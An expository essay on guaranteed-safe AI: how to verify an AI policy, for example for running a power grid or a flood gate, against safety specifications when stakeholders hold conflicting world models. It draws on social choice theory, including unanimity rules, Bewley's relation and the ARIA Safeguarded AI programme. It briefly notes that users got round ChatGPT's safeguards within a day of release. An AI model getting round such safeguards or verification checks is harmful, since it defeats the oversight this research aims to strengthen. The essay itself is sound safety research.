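# Verifying an AI policy in every stakeholder's world model

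## World models, safety specifications and parties who disagree about facts

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which, before an AI system may act, its developer must give a quantitative argument that it will stay within stated limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. The argument needs three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions change the world. A *safety specification* is a formal condition on the outcomes. A *verifier* proves, or at least bounds, how well the system meets the specification in the world model. The usual alternative is testing, which can find failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

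People have to write the world model, and they disagree about how the world works. If several organisations or groups must consent to an AI system, a safety proof that satisfies one of them may not convince another. One solution is to build a world model for each stakeholder (a party whose approval is required) and approve the system's behaviour only if it meets the safety specification in every model. Under this *unanimity rule*, nobody has to accept a risk estimate they disbelieve. However, the rule can be too cautious, leave no behaviour that can be approved, or give the most pessimistic party a veto.

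### From a power grid to a number

In a hypothetical example with made-up figures, an AI system is allowed to take over running a regional power grid, provided that the probability of a major blackout is at most 1% a year.

Stakeholders approve or reject a *policy*, a rule that specifies what the system does after each history of observations. For example, a policy might have the system start the reserve turbine if demand has climbed for an hour and the northern line is out of service. A policy may also randomise by assigning probabilities to several actions, from which the system draws one.

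The most familiar kind of world model for such a problem is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It lists the states the grid can be in (demand, weather, which lines are working, how full the batteries are) and the actions open to the controller, and it gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the grid got there. Dalrymple and colleagues use a wider definition, in which the system may see only part of the state and the model may return a set of probability distributions where nobody can defend a single one.

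The specification is then a function φ(π, m) that takes a policy π and a model m and returns a number between 0 and 1. For the grid, this number is the probability of at least one major blackout within the year. The *probability threshold* is the highest value the parties will tolerate, here 0.01, so the condition is φ(π, m) ≤ 0.01. Under a policy that meets this condition, major blackouts can still occur in up to about a thousand of every hundred thousand simulated years, and one could happen in the policy's first week.

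A verifier can compute φ exactly for a small MDP, but for a large one it can often only give an interval. An interval from 0.3% to 0.8% is enough for approval because it lies entirely below the 1% limit. If the interval runs from 0.6% to 1.3%, the developer must find a tighter proof or a safer policy, even though the true figure may be under 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where the proof is short enough for people to read and check. They consider guarantees strong from level 8 upward.

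### What a certificate proves

A successful verifier can issue a certificate, which is a record of its argument that a much simpler program can check. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, built a research programme around such certificates at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Powerful AI models would search for the proofs, and a small, formally verified checker would accept or reject them, so nobody would need to trust the models' reasoning. Balancing electricity grids was among the first applications he had in mind.

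A valid certificate proves that if the grid behaves as the world model describes, the yearly probability of a major blackout under this policy is at most 1%. It doesn't prove that the grid behaves that way. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to discount the guarantee for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably satisfies a specification over n steps in the model, then one should believe that the policy satisfies the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

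That floor falls quickly as the number of steps grows. With hourly steps, a year has n = 8,760, and an ε of one in ten thousand lowers the floor to about 42%. To keep the loss from model error under one percentage point, ε has to stay below roughly one in 870,000 per hour. These are worst-case figures, since a wrong step need not cause a blackout, but they give some idea of how much the floor depends on the model's accuracy.

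The proof also does not establish that the specification captures what people meant by it, or that the system in service is the same as the system in the proof. A measurable stand-in for harm can track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it. On whether the two systems match, Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second thesis of the ARIA programme, that a party that did not produce the verification needs good reason to believe it applies to the system at hand, and that a proof is "only worth as much as the set of parties willing to act ...".

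Dalrymple and colleagues expect certificates to help parties who have little trust in one another. They draw a comparison with nuclear treaties, which governments could ratify partly because each side could check what the other was doing. The comparison fits parties who doubt each other's honesty better than it fits parties who trust each other completely but disagree about facts, such as those about batteries.

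Another, more general objection is that the world is too complicated for anyone to model accurately enough. The same authors reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. That seems right, but once the assumptions are explicit, other people can read and reject them.

### Two parties and three policies

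Suppose that two parties must approve the new arrangement for the grid: the company that operates it and the public regulator. They have three policies to consider. Under P the AI system runs the grid and covers shortfalls mainly through a cable from a neighbouring region. Under Q it runs the grid and covers shortfalls mainly from local batteries. Under N people keep operating the grid by hand, as they do now. The operator's engineers trust the cable and fear that many batteries will fail together in a cold spell. The regulator's engineers think the opposite. Each party's model yields these yearly probabilities of a major blackout:

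| Policy | Operator's model | Regulator's model |
|---|---|---|
| P: AI control, relying on the cable | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Q: AI control, relying on the batteries | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| N: keep manual operation | 1.2% | 1.2% |

None of the three policies passes under both parties' models. Each party estimates that its favourite policy carries a fifth of the permitted risk, but the other party's model rules that policy out. Both parties think manual operation is over the limit.

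Because major blackouts are so rare, data would not soon settle the disagreement. If the years are independent, the probability of ten years of P without a major blackout is 98% on the operator's figure and 85% on the regulator's. Ten such years would therefore shift the odds between the two models by a factor of only 1.15, and somebody would have to approve P first to collect that evidence. So the two parties can be honest, competent and familiar with the same records, and still disagree widely for a long time.

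Their disagreement is about facts. They define a major blackout the same way and accept the same limit of 1%, so they would agree about P if they agreed about the cable and the batteries. They would disagree about values if the regulator accepted the operator's model but wanted a limit of 0.1%. P would still fail, because its 0.2% risk exceeds that limit. Studying the cable would not settle this dispute, which would be about how much risk is tolerable.

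The two cases are easy to confuse from outside because the regulator calls P too dangerous in both, but they need different remedies. Parties who want different limits can compromise by each giving up something they want. If they instead disagree about the facts, a compromise between their estimates of 0.2% and 1.6% would be a number that neither party believes.

Safety specifications and world models are not perfectly separate, because a party's specification can be worded in terms that depend on what the party believes. For example, Dalrymple's sample specification bounds the probability of harm to people who would have escaped it if the AI system had done nothing, and determining what would have happened in that case requires a world model.

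### Which models enter the set

Under Definition 3.1 of Dalrymple and colleagues, a guarantee may rest on a single world model, a set of models or a distribution over models. The choice between a set and a distribution can change the verdict on a policy. A distribution gives each model a weight, so results can be averaged across models. If the operator's and the regulator's models get equal weight, P and Q each come out at 0.9% and pass, while N fails. A set has no weights, and the cautious reading is that the specification must hold in every member. On that reading all three policies fail, even though the parties, models and threshold are the same.

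Dalrymple and colleagues adopt the cautious reading for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly. The world model may specify a set of ways each person might behave, rather than predict what each will do, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

Dalrymple is as strict in the ARIA thesis. He sets his rule against ordinary evaluations, in which a developer puts a finite list of questions to an AI model, estimates how often the answers are unsafe and releases the model if the rate is low enough. His own condition runs over an infinite family I of plausible initial conditions C of the deployment environment:

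for every C in I, the probability that the system's trajectory is unsafe, starting from C, is at most p%.

The difference between an initial condition and a theory of how grids fail is mostly notation. If we add a hidden variable to the starting state that records whether the cable or the batteries are the weak point, the operator's and the regulator's models become two initial conditions of one larger model.

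Neither document contains a rule for deciding whose models belong in the family. In Dalrymple's diagram of the workflow, trusted groups of expert users, scientific papers and scientific data feed the mathematical models, and people review every change. Collective deliberation feeds the safety specification separately. Dalrymple and colleagues divide the work in much the same way, saying that society's risk criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation and that domain experts should audit the models. They add that a regulator, or society at large, may challenge the developer's assumptions, but they do not say what happens if neither side convinces the other.

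The gap matters because a model can be included in the set for two reasons. The first is that it is true, or close enough to the truth that leaving it out would be reckless. The word "plausible" in Dalrymple's rule suggests this reason, as does the requirement in Definition 3.1 that the world model cover all relevant effects and, where feasible, err on the side of covering too much. The second is that the model belongs to somebody who has a right to be consulted, and the unanimity rule is based on this reason.

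Often the same models qualify on both grounds, but not always. Choosing models by who holds them includes a party's implausible theory of battery fires and excludes a sound model that no party holds. A certificate that covers every party's model gives each party an assurance in its own terms, but it is an assurance about the actual grid only if at least one party is close to right.

The highest level on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models uses no world model and instead requires the specification to hold in all possible worlds. This would avoid the question of whose models to include, but no policy for a power grid could pass, since in some possible world a storm knocks down every line.

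### Bargaining over preferences

Before he wrote ARIA's first thesis, its author had posted a draft under his online name in which stakeholders play a larger part. There davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, describes a sequence of steps:

1. AI services help people to build a formal world model, and other services help stakeholders to state what they want in its language.
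2. A learning algorithm finds policies that do well under various weightings of those wishes, while a verified simulator searches for ways in which the policies could go wrong.
3. A "bargaining solver" works out the utility of each policy to each stakeholder and picks one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for somebody without being worse for somebody else.
4. Stakeholders compare the result with the status quo and decide whether to deploy it, by a weighted majority vote or by some other procedure that such a majority prefers.

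The world model in this scheme is infra-Bayesian, meaning that it uses sets of probability distributions, and davidad calls it "really a large class of world models". But all stakeholders share one class. They give the solver their utilities but not their own models. For the grid, the operator's and the regulator's theories would both go into the shared class, and every party would face the same worst cases of 1.6% for P, 1.6% for Q and 1.2% for N. The bargaining would be about how much each party minds a blackout compared with, say, more expensive electricity.

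The draft addresses factual disputes through a version-control system for the model, which would record where people defer to each other and where they "agree to disagree". davidad does not specify how a recorded disagreement should affect a policy's approval. In March 2024 he marked the draft as largely outdated by the ARIA thesis.

ARIA's own work on stakeholders has dealt only with preferences. In the first thesis, Dalrymple saw a substantial risk that a recipe for systems that certifiably follow any specification could end up serving specifications in which affected people had too little say. He therefore planned a "sociotechnical gate", with collective deliberation about acceptable risks, bargaining solutions and a decision for or against each deployment. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals issued that October, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams. One of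 its questions was which mechanisms could best handle "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". That list covers differences in values but not in beliefs about what a policy will do.

By May 2026, ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann explains that AI had progressed faster than the original plan assumed and that timely international consensus on such gatekeeper systems had become less likely.

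Ammann's thesis retains the work on stakeholders. It asks how choices about acceptable risk can be legitimate with respect to the people they affect, and calls for both deliberation among diverse groups and quantitative bargaining solutions, including for cases where information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk is incomplete. A neighbouring part of the thesis, on how people and AI systems should work together, addresses beliefs. It calls for tools that help stakeholders articulate their assumptions as well as their goals, even when several parties each hold a piece of the knowledge. Building a model for each party would require such tools. Ammann does not say which parties' assumptions a certificate must then respect.

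ARIA also funds Markus Brill's project *Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems*, which draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. One of the project's publications is *Where Should Society Draw the Line? A Social Choice Approach to Collective Consent* (2026).

The operator and the regulator already want the same risk limit, so a method for combining preferences about risk has little to combine. They could still bargain over the limit. If they loosened it, the first of the three current policies to pass would be N, at 1.2%, which each party believes is six times as dangerous as its own favourite.

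## What must hold in whose model

Number the parties 1 to n and let mᵢ be party i's world model. As long as all parties accept the same specification φ and the same limit t, the unanimity rule approves a policy π if and only if

φ(π, mᵢ) ≤ t for every party i.

The rule requires a single policy to pass in every party's model. It would be much easier to show that for every party i some policy, possibly a different one for each party, passes in mᵢ. The grid meets this weaker condition, because P passes in the operator's model and Q passes in the regulator's, but none of P, Q and N passes in both. A developer could therefore prove to each party, in that party's own model, that it had found a policy within the 1% limit, and still have no policy that both parties would let it run.

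The weaker condition is not enough, because the AI system has to start without knowing which model is true, and even ten years without a major blackout would give it little evidence. If it could learn this at the outset, the weaker condition would be enough, since the system would run P in the operator's world and Q in the regulator's.

Let Aᵢ be the set of policies that pass in party i's model. The admissible policies are those that lie in all of these sets at once:

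A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ.

Each new party's set joins the intersection, which can remove admissible policies but cannot add any. A developer who wants approval therefore has a reason to keep the list of parties short. If the parties, their models and the limit stay fixed, the developer can find more admissible policies only by considering more policies.

### Tossing a coin between P and Q

Suppose that at the start of the year the AI system tosses a fair coin and runs P for the whole year if it lands heads and Q if it lands tails. In the operator's model, the probability of a major blackout is

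½ × 0.2% + ½ × 1.6% = 0.9%.

In the regulator's model the two terms are swapped, so the sum is the same. Both parties therefore put this policy under the 1% limit, although the operator rejects Q on its own and the regulator rejects P on its own. The coin need not be exactly fair, because the policy passes in both models as long as the probability of P is between 3/7 and 4/7, or roughly 43% and 57%. Below that range it fails in the operator's model, and above it in the regulator's. A third party who put P and Q at 1.1% each would reject every mixture of the two.

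Averaging the two models also gave 0.9%, but here each party keeps its own model and averages only over the coin, which they agree about.

However, each party faces a 50% chance of spending the year under a policy it considers unsafe. If the coin lands heads, the regulator gets P, which it estimates has a 1.6% risk, and would veto it if it still could. If the coin lands tails, the operator is in the same position with Q. The arrangement works only if both parties give up their veto before the toss.

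One reply is that the specification limits the probability of a blackout as calculated at the start of the year, and that every policy has good and bad branches from there. The operator's 0.2% for P is an average over mild and stormy years, and the risk in a very stormy year may well be over 1%, yet nobody rejects P for that reason. Unlike the risk from the weather, though, the risk from the coin is avoidable, because people can look at the coin and call off the policy before it starts. I expect a regulator would struggle to explain, after a blackout under P, why it went ahead with a policy it had already judged to be over the limit.

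The parties could avoid the toss by alternating P and Q weekly. If the risk is even across the year, each party's figure is still about 0.9%, but each party has to accept the policy it distrusts every other week. A party that dislikes both arrangements can ask for a stricter specification, under which every policy the coin might select must itself be within the limit. Randomising then never helps, and the two parties cannot both approve any of P, Q and N.

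### When the specifications differ too

The operator and the regulator want the same thing, but in general each party i may have its own specification φᵢ and limit tᵢ. The unanimity rule then has two versions.

- The *own-model version* checks each party's specification in that party's model: φᵢ(π, mᵢ) ≤ tᵢ for every i. This takes n checks.
- The *every-model version* checks each party's specification in everybody's model: φᵢ(π, mⱼ) ≤ tᵢ for every i and every j. This takes n² checks.

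With ten parties, checking each party's specification only in that party's own model takes ten checks, while checking it in every party's model takes a hundred. The every-model version also requires each model to cover the harms that the other parties care about, even if its owner would never have included them. If all parties share one specification and one limit, the two versions are the same requirement.

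A policy that passes the own-model version meets party i's specification if party i's model is right, but even then it may violate everyone else's. A policy that passes the every-model version meets all the specifications if at least one of the models is right.

The own-model version has a problem, though it may look like the natural reading of consent because each party judges its own interests by its own model. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem with a duel. Two gentlemen agree to fight, and either may still back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A man who gives himself a probability p of winning wants to fight if p − 5(1 − p) > 0, that is, if p exceeds five sixths, or about 83%. Each man puts his own chance at 85% or more, so both prefer the duel.

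They can't both be right. Under any belief that the two men could share, their expected values add up to −4, so at least one of them would be better off at home. Yet under the *Pareto principle*, society should prefer whatever everybody prefers, so it should prefer the duel. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. The men have opposite tastes and opposite beliefs, and the two disagreements cancel out. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that the men's agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel, not that society should forbid it.

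Spurious unanimity can also affect the choice of a procedure. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes voters who must decide whether an amendment should need a two-thirds majority. The amendment's supporters and opponents each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side, so everyone backs the two-thirds rule because they expect to win under it.

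An AI policy can pass the own-model version in the same way. Suppose that an AI system operates a flood gate upstream of two towns, East and West, and that its policy is to open the gate whenever the river is high. East's engineers believe that the released water runs west. West's engineers believe that it runs east. Each town's specification limits the yearly probability of a serious flood in that town to 1%. With made-up figures, the models say:

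| | East's model | West's model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flood in East | 0.1% | 20% |
| Serious flood in West | 20% | 0.1% |

The own-model version checks East's flood risk in East's model and West's flood risk in West's model. Both are 0.1%, so the policy passes. The every-model version also checks East's risk in West's model and West's risk in East's model. Both are 20%, so the policy fails. If either town's engineers are right, one of the towns faces a 20% risk of a serious flood every year, even though the policy passes the own-model check.

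A single specification covering both towns would have caught the problem, because in both models, the probability that at least one town floods is 20% or more. The grid doesn't have this problem because the operator and the regulator both count every major blackout, whoever suffers from it. The own-model version is most dangerous when each party's specification covers only harm to itself.

### One planner for all the parties

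One way to avoid such trouble would be to replace the parties with a single planner who has one world model and one scale of values, and who always follows the parties when they agree. Harsanyi showed in 1955 that this works for parties who share the same beliefs. If the parties and the planner all maximise expected utility, and the planner is indifferent whenever every party is, then the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities.

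If a planner has one probability distribution and one utility function, and follows every unanimous preference, then disagreement about beliefs leads to dictatorship. This is how *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) summarises the impossibility that Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) proved.

Suppose each party cares about something that no other party does, such as a payment to it alone. Consider bets on whether the cable is the grid's weak point, with all winnings and losses going to the operator. The regulator is indifferent between any two such bets, so the planner, who has to follow unanimous preferences, must rank them as the operator does. The planner must therefore adopt the operator's probability for the cable, unless it gives the operator's interests no weight. In the same way, bets that matter only to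 the regulator force the planner to adopt the regulator's probability. If the operator's probability is 10% and the regulator's is 90%, the planner can't adopt both, so one of the parties must get a weight of zero.

The assumption that each party has its own interests matters. If the operator and the regulator cared only about blackouts, they would have the same utility function, and a planner could follow their unanimous preferences by averaging their beliefs. Real companies and regulators also care about profits, budgets and blame.

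Perhaps the theorem shows only that demanding exact probabilities is a mistake. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon (2016) let each party hold a set of distributions and prefer one option to another only if every distribution in the set supports that preference. As Kurata and Nakamura (2025) state the result in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, a planner who follows unanimous preferences can give every party some weight if all their sets share at least one distribution. Suppose the operator thinks the probability that the cable is the weak point could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, and the regulator thinks it could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. A planner whose own set stays between 40% and 60% can then give weight to both parties.

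Nakamura shows that this way out is narrower than it looks, because people usually find some of the probabilities in their range more plausible than others. In Nakamura's model, a party has a utility function u and a function c that assigns each distribution p a number from zero upwards, where a lower number means that p is more plausible and the most plausible distributions get zero. The party considers option f at least as good as option g if, for every p,

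E_p[u(f)] + c(p) ≥ E_p[u(g)].

An implausible distribution p has a large c(p), which makes the inequality easy to satisfy, so p can rarely block a preference. If the planner follows unanimous preferences and gives party i the weight αᵢ, then the planner's own function c₀ must satisfy c₀(p) ≥ αᵢcᵢ(p) for every party and every p. The planner also finds some distribution most plausible, and c₀ is zero there. At that distribution, cᵢ must be zero for every party with a positive weight, so all these parties must share a most plausible distribution.

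If the operator considers 30% most plausible and the regulator 70%, one of them gets no weight, and the overlap between their ranges no longer prevents this. The same would happen with 49% and 51%. This follows even if Nakamura's planner has incomplete or intransitive preferences. According to Nakamura, it is an open question whether some reasonable weakening of the Pareto principle would let such a planner avoid this result.

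The unanimity rule avoids these theorems because it keeps the parties' models separate and returns a yes or a no for each policy, without forming a single belief or ranking. (An agreement can also avoid them by shifting weight over time towards the party whose predictions turn out better.) But choosing between the rule's two versions still means deciding how to treat unanimity that rests on contradictory beliefs.

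### Which agreements should count

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respond to the impossibility by restricting the Pareto principle. Their planner has to follow a unanimous preference only when all parties agree on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. They prove that society's belief must then be a weighted combination of the parties' beliefs, and its utility a weighted combination of their utilities. For the grid, this supports averaging the models. P and Q both pass under averaging, at 0.9% each, so the result is an argument against the unanimity rule.

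The restriction may not be tight enough, either. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian Social Aggregation with Almost-Objective Uncertainty*, discuss complementary ignorance, in which people agree on a probability only because each has different private information. Under the restricted principle, society must still follow them.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, leave more room for disagreement. Under their criterion, an option f dominates g if two things are true:

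1. Everyone whom the change affects prefers f to g according to their own beliefs.
2. There is at least one belief such that, if all of these people held it, they would all still prefer f to g.

The second condition excludes pure bets. In one of their examples, Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. They each stake a dollar on it. Ann gains in expectation only if the probability is above one half, and Bill only if it is below, so no shared belief can justify the bet for both.

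Other deals survive large disagreements. Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose the $1 million invested in it if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 90% but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at only 30%, but he is willing to provide the million for half of the profit, since he expects to gain 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. Both would accept the deal whether the chance was 30% or 90%, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

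These criteria compare two options, but a safety specification compares a policy with a fixed limit. We can apply the criteria to specifications by replacing "prefers f to g" with "finds the risk within its limit". The no-betting criterion then supports the own-model version, with the added requirement that there be a single shared model in which all the specifications hold.

The flood policy fails this test if the shared model has to be a mixture of the two towns' models. Let w be the shared probability that the water runs west. East's risk is within 1% only if w is at least about 95.5%, and West's only if w is at most about 4.5%. A smaller gate could pass if it exposed whichever town receives the water to a 1.5% risk and the other town to 0.1%. At w = 50%, each town's risk would be 0.8%, so both specifications would hold in the shared model. The smaller gate would still fail the every-model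 version, because in each town's model the other town's risk is 1.5%.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler let the parties use any shared belief, even one outside the range of their own beliefs. They reason that if people disagree, some of them must be wrong, and then all of them might be. Allowing any belief would be disastrous for safety specifications, because the towns could point to a world in which it never rains hard, where every flood policy passes. Gilboa et al. recognise a version of this problem, in which f can pass the test just because someone has added to the model a state where f brings everybody eternal bliss. They conclude that the possible states must be defined with care. For an AI policy, it would be safer to admit only mixtures of the parties' models, a variant they also mention.

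One proposed use resembles certification. A regulator of financial markets could require a pension fund and an investment bank to show a shared belief under which neither loses from a proposed trade. The regulator would not have to learn what either party really believes, which helps because parties may misreport their beliefs if approval depends on them.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) goes further toward the every-model version. Its main example is a bet about a pillow. Joe is 90% sure that the filling is natural, and Bob is 90% sure that it is artificial. They bet $100, but they have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner must pay $50 for a new one. Each man expects to gain $35. Under any single belief, though, the $100 only changes hands, and together they lose $50.

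Under their criterion, one option is *belief-neutral superior* to another if total expected welfare is at least as high under every reasonable belief, and higher under at least one. The reasonable beliefs are all the mixtures of the parties' own beliefs. A related definition doesn't use a formula for total welfare. An allocation is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under each reasonable belief, some alternative would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may differ from belief to belief. In Joe's view, for example, both men would do better if Bob handed him $80 and they left the pillow alone, while in Bob's view Joe should hand over the $80. An allocation is *belief-neutral efficient* if no such alternative exists under any reasonable belief.

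This criterion differs from the no-betting criterion mainly in requiring the verdict to hold under all the beliefs being considered, not just one shared belief. It can therefore rank the pillow bet as worse than no bet, whereas the no-betting criterion leaves the two unranked. Brunnermeier and colleagues justify this by the effect each man has on the other. Joe believes that his bet takes money from Bob, even though Bob disagrees. They call this an externality, though one of the three co-authors disputes that use of the word. East is in the same position as Joe because, under East's own model, the policy it approves will flood West.

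*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) matches the every-model version even more closely. Under its *unanimity Pareto* criterion, each party must prefer one option to the other under every party's belief, including the others'. With n parties and n beliefs, that is n² comparisons.

The coin flip between P and Q does well on all of these criteria. Its risk is 0.9% in the operator's model, in the regulator's model and in every mixture of the two, while the risk of manual operation is 1.2% in all of them. The parties don't need to disagree to prefer the coin flip. Unlike the duel, it protects both parties against being wrong about the cable and the batteries.

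### The price of checking every model

The every-model version can block what a party wants because of other parties' models, even on matters that concern only that party. Suppose East wants the AI system to let a park flood now and then, and only East cares about the park. If East's model puts the risk of serious damage there at 0.5% and West's puts it at 3%, the every-model version blocks the plan, while the own-model version leaves the decision to East. Nakamura calls this kind of deference *liberalism*, meaning that society should follow an individual on choices that matter only to that individual. The impossibility argument also depends on this deference, which requires the planner to adopt each party's probabilities for that party's private bets.

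Brunnermeier and colleagues admit that their criterion is paternalistic, but they aim it at groups. They wouldn't use it to make a single investor diversify if she put most of her wealth into one company. Their planner must also have good evidence that somebody's beliefs are distorted. That justification for discounting a party's own judgement is weaker if the operator and the regulator have both reasoned well from poor data. The every-model version is less paternalistic in one way, because it includes all the own-model checks and so never imposes a policy that a party considers unsafe for itself. It can only withhold policies that the parties want. A sensible compromise would be to use the every-model version for policies that affect several parties, and to leave choices that affect only one party to that party's own model.

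Criteria of this kind often can't settle which policy is better. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza 2025) notes that the belief-neutral criterion leaves some policies unranked because it requires agreement across all plausible beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues show this with a modified version of their example. Bob now suspects that the pillow contains poison, and removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to society, so the bet creates value under Bob's belief and destroys it under Joe's. When their criterion can't classify the options as efficient or inefficient, they advise the planner not to intervene, which in a market means that the trade goes ahead. Under the unanimity rule, by contrast, a policy doesn't run if the models conflict on it.

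A more radical objection comes from *Regulation based on differences in beliefs*, a paper on financial regulation. It proposes three conditions for a consistent regulator:

- The regulator doesn't object to trades between people with identical beliefs.
- If it accepts several unrelated trades of that kind, it also accepts them as a package.
- If it accepts a package of two unrelated trades, it also accepts each of them alone.

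Only a policy of allowing everything satisfies all three. This is a serious problem for a regulator who wants to ban bets and nothing else, but less serious for safety limits, which violate the condition about packages even when everybody agrees on the facts. Two unrelated arrangements, each with a 0.9% risk of a major blackout, pass a 1% limit separately, but together they carry a risk of about 1.8% and fail.

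Finally, consent must mean that a party finds the policy safe, not just that it can't show the policy to be unsafe. Kurata and Nakamura give an example in which two politicians, Ann and Bob, both believe only that the probability of state A is between 20% and 80%, and that state B will occur otherwise. A reform would give Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and would give Bob the reverse, while the status quo gives each of them 0. Ann can't say that the status quo is at least as good, because the reform's expected value to her is 10 if the probability of A is 80%. Bob can't say so either, because its expected value to him is 10 if that probability is 20%. If failing to reject the reform counted as consent, it would go through, even though it leaves them 40 worse off in total in either state.

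## Bewley's unanimity ranking and its maxmin completion

The unanimity rule sorts policies into those that pass in every party's model and those that don't, but it doesn't rank the policies within either group. The parties need a ranking if several policies pass and they have to choose one, or if none passes and somebody still has to run the grid. Economists have studied how to rank options using a set of probability distributions, mostly to describe one person who can't tell which distribution is right. Their mathematics also works for several parties if each party's model takes the place of one distribution, but some of their arguments for using it don't apply to more than one person.

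### A ranking with gaps

Economists call the options *acts*. An act assigns a lottery with known odds to every possible state of the world. In the grid example, the state can be which party's model is right, so P is the act with a 0.2% risk of a major blackout if the operator is right and a 1.6% risk if the regulator is. If a year without a major blackout has a utility u of 1 and a year with one has a utility of 0, the expected utility of a policy is 1 minus its blackout risk.

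Let C be a set of probability distributions over the states. *Bewley's relation*, named after the economist Truman Bewley, ranks acts as follows:

f ≽* g if and only if E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in C.

The left-hand side means that f is at least as good as g. If the operator and the regulator are the only parties, C contains the distribution that puts all probability on the operator's model, the one that puts all probability on the regulator's, and every weighted average of the two. The averages don't affect the ranking, because a policy that does better in both models also does better in every average of them.

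The relation ranks the coin flip between P and Q above manual operation (N), because the coin flip has a risk of 0.9% in both models and N has a risk of 1.2%. P and N are *incomparable*, meaning that the relation ranks neither above the other, because P is safer in the operator's model and N is safer in the regulator's. P is also incomparable with Q and with the coin flip.

Expected utility theory doesn't allow such gaps. Its *completeness* axiom requires that, of any two acts, at least one is at least as good as the other. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, drops this axiom but keeps the rest, including *transitivity* (if f beats g and g beats h, then f beats h) and *independence* (mixing f and g with the same third act, in the same proportions, doesn't change their order). He also keeps completeness for lotteries with known odds, so people can still rank a known risk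 of 0.9% against one of 1.2%. He proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms ranks acts by a set of distributions. He works with strict preference, though, so f must do better than g under every distribution to rank above it.

Bewley first circulated the paper in 1986. He wanted to make precise Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. He was also puzzled that people who disagree so seldom bet with each other. If two people with the same aims and information both maximise expected utility and still decide differently, they generally have different probabilities, so there is some bet both would want to make. In Bewley's theory, two people bet on an event only if the lowest probability one gives it exceeds the highest the other gives it.

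The unanimity rule is a special case of Bewley's relation. Let x be a lottery with a known 1% risk of a major blackout. A policy π is admissible exactly when π ≽* x. Approval therefore compares every policy with one fixed lottery, while a ranking compares the policies with each other, so a policy can rank above another and still not be approved. Suppose the AI system runs P with probability 30% and Q with probability 70%. The risk is 1.18% in the operator's model and 0.62% in the regulator's. Both parties consider this safer than manual operation (N), but it exceeds the 1% limit in the operator's model. The mixed policy beats N in both models if the probability of P is between about 29% and 71%, but it is admissible only if that probability is between 43% and 57%.

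### Inertia

Bewley's relation often leaves several policies to choose from. With two parties, P, Q and every mixture of them are *undominated*, meaning that no available policy is better in both models. Choosing freely among incomparable policies can do harm. Suppose the grid runs under the coin flip, and the parties switch from the coin flip to P and later from P to N, because the policies in each switch are incomparable. Neither switch is clearly a mistake, but together they raise the risk from 0.9% to 1.2% in both models.

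Bewley prevents this with an *inertia assumption*, under which a person leaves the status quo only for an alternative that is better under every distribution. This blocks both harmful swaps and still lets the parties move from N to the coin flip. However, the outcome depends on the status quo. If the grid already ran under P, the parties would keep P, because neither the coin flip nor N is safer in the operator's model.

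Bewley points out that rationality permits inertia but doesn't require it. He offers three versions of the inertia assumption. In the first, the new option comes as a surprise, and the status quo is whatever the person had planned to do before. In the second, the person expects new options to arrive and uses one only if doing so is better under every distribution than ignoring it. Bewley proves that an undominated plan of this sort exists if, among other things, the new options are independent of everything else the person has to decide. In the third and loosest version, people can't plan for everything, so they work with rough plans and give one up only for an improvement.

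This last version can leave a person worse off than necessary, as one of his examples shows. A man will earn either 3 or 5 units of money later, and he puts the probability of the lower income between 1/6 and 1/3. He borrows 2 units now. Someone then offers him insurance against the lower income. Buying it would help him if the probability is 1/3 and hurt him if it is 1/6, so he sticks to his plan and declines. If he had foreseen the offer, he could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy a little insurance, which would have been better at every probability in his range. Parties who review changes to an AI policy one at a time could likewise reject each change when a package of changes would have benefited every party.

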